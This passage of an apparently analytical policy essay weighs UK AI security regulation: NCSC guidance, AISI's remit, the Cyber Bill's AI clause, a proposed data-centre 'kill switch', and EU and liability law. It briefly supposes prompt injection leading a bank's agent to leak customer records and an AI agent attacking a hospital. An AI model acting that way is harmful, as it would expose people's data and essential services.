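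LBC reported that Birtwistle pointed to scandals over biased systems in countries including Australia and the Netherlands. The Dutch case makes this objection hard to answer. The tax authority used software that treated foreign nationality as a sign of possible fraud, and officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits. Nobody had hacked the software, and a developer could meet every "shall" in the AI Code of Practice and still build a system like it. The NCSC expressly left tests for fairness out of the 2023 Guidelines.

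The security framing also gives more weight to bodies that the public cannot easily scrutinise. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover GCHQ, and therefore the NCSC. It does cover DSIT, AISI's parent department, but DSIT can withhold information that came from GCHQ or relates to it. The more closely AISI works with the NCSC, the more of its work could fall under that exemption. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, raised a related concern about the military. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* took AISI's partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. If that is right, AISI could have to judge the safety of models that its own partners want to use.

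Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also disliked AISI's new name, but wanted the institute to help organisations adopt AI rather than study more harms. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Bhatti complained that the government was "doubling down" on narrow risks.

The NCSC and DSIT answer the charge of narrowness by arguing that AI cannot be safe unless it is secure. The 2023 Guidelines describe cyber security as "a necessary precondition" for safety, fairness and privacy, among other things. An attacker who can alter a model's training data can indeed undo its developer's work on fairness. But security alone does not make AI fair, and the Dutch software would have been just as unfair on a perfectly secure computer. The argument supports funding the NCSC's work, but it is a poor reason to stop AISI from studying bias.

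Kyle replied that other parts of DSIT would deal with bias. That argument is better in principle, because a specialist body does not have to study everything, but the schemes he named do not obviously replace AISI's ability to test the most advanced models.

Ministers have a stronger reply to the fear that "security" would exclude the danger of AI systems escaping human control, a central concern of the AI safety movement. Kyle had already warned in a letter of February 2025 that risks could come "from the models themselves". In October 2026 the government said it would consider loss of control, along with the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, as part of the regime around the Cyber Bill. But the October measures deal with agents, cyber defence and essential services, and do not address Birtwistle's objection about bias.

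## Is voluntary guidance enough?

Voluntary guidance can be enough for companies that want secure AI and need to know how to build it. It has little effect on companies that would rather save the money, and the NCSC's own assessment in November 2026 suggests that Britain has many such companies. The government is now seeking legal powers, but most will not apply for years, and few of them cover how to secure an AI model.

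### The objections to the 2023 Guidelines

Soon after the launch, TechFinitive's *NCSC AI development guidelines fall short, security experts say* quoted three security specialists who liked parts of the document but wanted more from it. Chris Hughes of the software security company Endor Labs made the most basic objection, that suppliers "can choose to follow the guidance — or not". He contrasted the guidance with EU texts that use "must" instead of "should". Hughes was also a fellow at CISA, which had published the Guidelines with the NCSC, so he was unlikely to be hostile to them.

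His contrast was premature, because the EU's AI Act was still a draft in November 2023 and bound nobody either. He also left out the law that British companies already had to obey. If a bank's chatbot leaks customer records, the Information Commissioner's Office can fine the bank under data protection law for failing to take appropriate security measures, and it has cited NCSC guidance in past penalty notices. But this law covers only personal data, and the regulator usually acts after a leak has happened.

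Joseph Thacker of the security company AppOmni found the Guidelines "still pretty vague in applications of practical actions". He had a point, because the NCSC tells a bank, for example, to restrict what its chatbot can do, but not which actions to block or how to test the block. DSIT's implementation guide and ETSI's companion document have since filled in much of this detail for the AI Code of Practice. Hughes said the Guidelines were of little help to organisations with decent security. If so, they are most useful to organisations with weak security, which are probably the least likely to read them.

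The hardest objection to answer is that nobody checks whether companies follow the Guidelines. Joseph Carson of the security company Delinea came closest to raising it at the time, hoping that wider endorsement might lead to regulation under which "accountability will be enforced". Three years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in how the UK regulates AI, including the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims. Ministers have conceded part of this. In a written statement of 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Narayan told MPs that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their own technology.

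### The case for advice

Advice is quicker to produce than legislation. Heaton notes that the NCSC labelled its August 2026 guidance on agents interim, so it could publish without waiting for the formal version. The Cyber Bill has been in development for more than five years, according to *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026).

But Parliament could put a general duty on AI providers and leave the technical detail to guidance that the NCSC keeps up to date. The 2018 Regulations take a similar approach with electricity companies, setting a broad duty and leaving Ofgem to judge whether they have met it.

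The same answer applies to most of the argument that AI changes too quickly for legislation. A law requiring a particular filter against prompt injection might be obsolete within months. A duty to limit what an AI system can do if an attacker takes control of it would have stayed relevant, since the NCSC recommended such limits in 2023 and based its 2026 advice on agents on the same idea.

A better reason to begin with advice is that countries can agree on it faster. Agencies from 18 countries backed the same text less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT, and they would almost certainly have needed much longer to agree on binding rules. But the text did not require any agency to act. Binding rules can also affect companies in other countries, because a British company that sells an AI product in Germany has to follow EU law there.

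The Guidelines have been most influential as a draft for later texts, DSIT's code and the ETSI standard. Ministers decide whether such a text becomes law, and this can take years. For internet-connected consumer devices, the government published a voluntary code with 13 guidelines in October 2018, and the first legal requirements took effect in April 2024. They covered only three of the 13, including a ban on default passwords that are easy to guess. At that pace, the first legal requirements from the AI Code of Practice would take effect in mid-2030.

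### What EU law requires

The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, now contains the "must" that Hughes wanted. It has two main cyber security duties:

| Who has to comply | What they have to do | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones | Give the model and the physical infrastructure behind it adequate protection | Since 2 August 2025 for new models, with fines possible since 2 August 2026; from 2 August 2027 for older models |
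| Providers of high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid | Make the system resistant to attacks, including corrupted training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices |

The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards that companies need to comply were not ready. Words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" are no more precise than the NCSC's, so making a rule binding does not answer Thacker's complaint. Regulators and companies still need detailed texts like those the NCSC and ETSI produce.

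The Act also leaves out many ordinary products. A bank's AI system for deciding who gets a loan is high-risk, but a chatbot for branch opening hours generally is not, even if an attacker could use it to reach customers' records. Other EU laws may apply to the chatbot. *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists five EU frameworks that can cover an AI agent, depending on what it does, where it operates and who uses it.

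One of the five, the Cyber Resilience Act, is closer to the NCSC's idea of secure by design. It makes manufacturers responsible for the security of software and connected devices they sell in the EU. Since September 2026, they have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and most of the other duties apply from December 2027. The UK has no equivalent for software in general.

### "Tech on the cheap"

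When the NCSC published its annual review in November 2026, it blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, because AI can now find and exploit weaknesses they have tolerated for years. It warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and called for urgent investment (*Cyber chief*, 2026).

The NCSC's advice may have failed, or organisations may have understood it but had too little reason to pay to follow it. There is some evidence for both. Hardly any businesses name the NCSC when interviewers ask where they get advice, so many small firms may not have received its guidance. But nearly half of the businesses that recognised official guidance said in the government's survey that they had done nothing about it, and better publicity would not change that.

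Incentives explain this second group well. Suppose a software company saves £1 million by skipping security work, and a hospital that uses the product later loses £10 million in an attack. Unless the hospital can recover its loss from the company, skipping the work made commercial sense. Most customers cannot tell which products are insecure, so they cannot refuse to buy them.

The NCSC has some interest in this explanation, which puts less of the blame on its own work, but it was making the argument well before the review. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had been saying since 2024 that the market did not reward companies for building secure products, and in 2025 the agency called publicly for a new policy agenda on insecure technology. It has also supported regulation, and its director of national resilience called the announcement of the Cyber Bill in July 2024 "a landmark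 moment". A government agency could hardly have opposed the government's bill, so the NCSC's unprompted complaints about the market are better evidence of what it thinks. A call for urgent investment, however, is still advice to organisations that have already chosen not to spend the money.

### Whom the Cyber Bill covers

The Cyber Bill would extend the 2018 Regulations, which already apply to operators of essential services such as energy, water and transport, and to some digital services. Westminster Brief's account of the Lords second reading lists the main additions:

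- data centres above a certain size, which would count as essential services
- "large load controllers", which manage large flows of electricity to or from smart appliances
- large and medium-sized managed service providers, which run or protect other organisations' IT and so have deep access to their systems

Regulators could also designate critical suppliers, whose failure would seriously disrupt an essential service. All these organisations would have to manage the risks to their networks and report serious incidents. They would have to send a basic notification within 24 hours of learning about an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Data centres, managed service providers and certain digital services would then have to tell customers likely to have been harmed.

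The NCSC would receive the notifications at the same time as the regulators but would gain no power to inspect or fine anyone. The reports would still be valuable to it, because it now learns of many attacks only when victims choose to report them. Organisations would also have to report some serious breaches that had not yet disrupted a service, such as an intruder waiting inside a power company's network.

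*The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, by the law firm Travers Smith, describes the Bill as narrower and less prescriptive about security measures than NIS2, the EU's equivalent law. As introduced, the Bill did little about the security of AI itself. It would require data centres to protect the buildings and networks in which AI models run, but would not require anyone to protect the models from prompt injection. The Bill also does not cover most software makers.

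The Bill is not yet law. MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists a vote that day on a motion to reject one of them. Peers are due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December. Both Houses must normally agree on the same text before the Bill can become law.

Royal Assent will change little at first. ADS, the defence and aerospace trade body, explains in *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations* that the Bill will take effect in phases and that many measures need secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) expects the main duties to begin around 2028, and the NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure by about then.

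### The AI amendment

On 12 October 2026, alongside the new work on agent incidents, ministers said they would consider using the Bill to protect essential services from AI risks. A week later they tabled a new clause. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from happening again. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry are to follow. The government also promised to share information abroad only with the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes countries.

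Elle Smith reads the clause much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (UnHerd, 2026). On this reading, the government could inspect AI companies, test their platforms, require developers to test their own models, and penalise those that refused. Smith argues that an AI developer could fall under the Bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model.

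On this reading, if an electricity company uses an AI agent to schedule repairs, the American developer of the agent's underlying model might have to let British officials test the model. The company might instead have adapted a Chinese developer's open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The same duty could then apply to the Chinese developer, which might have no contract with the company, no office in Britain and no idea that anyone was using its model on the grid. Ministers would find it very hard to penalise the developer, and they could not recall copies of the model. They might do better to put the duty on the electricity company, where they can enforce it.

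The government's stated purpose and Smith's description are compatible, since officials may need to test a model to understand why it caused an incident. But a power that officials use after an incident would work like an accident investigation, while a power to test any model in use on the grid would be closer to routine supervision. How the power works in practice will depend largely on the secondary legislation and how ministers use it.

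Some MPs want to go further. Computer Weekly reported on a "kill switch" amendment from the Labour and Co-operative MP Alex Sobel, which the campaign group Control AI supports. It would let the government shut down data centres if an AI system posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also lists the lack of a power to stop dangerous AI as one of its ten gaps. A power to inspect models addresses a different concern, since investigating why an AI agent attacked a hospital would not stop an attack in progress.

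### Too narrow and too broad

In a report published eight days before the Commons vote, the Lords National Resilience Committee accepted that the Bill would provide "useful baseline requirements" but found that "its scope is limited", as Martin reported. The committee wanted ministers to extend cyber regulation to more organisations and give regulators the resources to enforce it. It also said the government "appears complacent".

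The public sector is the clearest gap. Most of it falls outside the Bill, although Michael Brunton-Spall, a senior official in the Government Cyber Unit, told the committee that government and the public sector had "extremely low levels of resilience". Ministers can instruct departments without a new law, but a department has less to fear from another part of government than a water company has from its regulator. According to ADS, the Bill would let regulators recover the full cost of their work, which partly answers the complaint about resources.

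Smith worries that ministers are taking too much power over AI with too little debate. The timing supports the concern about debate. The Commons had finished considering the Bill in detail in June, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026), so MPs never examined the clause in committee. Smith expected a single day in late October to be the only real chance for scrutiny. Parliament has had a little more time than that, but debates on amendments passing between the Houses are usually short. The promised secondary legislation will not make up for this, because Parliament can normally only accept or reject such rules as a whole.

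Regulating foreign companies is less unusual than Smith suggests. The law firm Travers Smith notes that the Bill applies to data centre operators and other newly regulated companies that provide services in the UK, wherever they are based. Nearly all leading AI developers are foreign, so a law that exempted foreign developers would not cover them.

Smith also argues that regulation could make Britain lose access to the best models, which its defenders need to find flaws before attackers do. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI. By her account, 7% of new models came out later in Britain than in America or never came out there, and for the EU the figure was 11%. These figures only weakly support her case against the clause. The UK delays happened before the clause existed and in a country with no general AI law, so something else must have caused them, perhaps data protection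 rules or a company's commercial choices. Smith does not say how long the delays lasted or whether they affected the models that security teams use. The higher EU figure is consistent with more regulation causing more delay, but a gap of four percentage points between two places that differ in many ways cannot establish this.

Access could still be at risk, because an American company could decide that the British market is not worth an inspection, particularly if officials asked for sensitive details about an unreleased model. Ministers could reduce this risk by limiting the inspection power to models that essential services use and by accepting tests that AISI has already done.

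The peers and Smith mostly focus on different parts of the Bill, so both could be right. Parliament could require more organisations to secure their own systems, as the committee wants, while setting tighter limits on when ministers may inspect an AI developer.

### Liability for insecure technology

In its October 2026 budget, the government promised to consult on liability for insecure technology. This addresses the problem the NCSC identified more directly than the Cyber Bill does, because it could move the cost of a flaw from the customer to the maker. At present, the hospital in the earlier example would probably bear most of its own loss. Software contracts usually cap what the supplier has to pay, and English courts rarely award damages for purely financial loss to someone who has no contract with the company at fault.

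The EU has already done some of this. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defect can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless, and a court can consider weak cyber security when deciding whether a product was defective. But the directive covers only harm to individuals, such as injury or the loss of personal data, so the hospital could not use it to claim for its cancelled operations.

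A British liability law could give the NCSC's guidance legal weight without making it compulsory. A court deciding whether an AI company had taken reasonable care would need a benchmark, and the ETSI standard would be an obvious candidate. A developer could still ignore the standard, but it would have to explain why to a judge if it were sued, and insurers might well ask about it before then.

Prompt injection would make such a law hard to write. If hostile text on a web page causes a bank's agent to leak customer records, the model's developer, the company that built the agent and the bank that gave it access may all have contributed. Because nobody yet knows how to prevent such attacks completely, making the developer pay for every leak would punish careful companies along with careless ones, and might drive some of them out of the market. Requiring only reasonable precautions would be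 fairer, but victims would then have to prove what went wrong inside a system they cannot inspect.

Liability also works slowly, and only where someone can afford to sue. A software company may change its behaviour if it expects to have to compensate a hospital in five years. An inspector who can order repairs now is more useful for a power grid that the NCSC expects attackers to target within two years.
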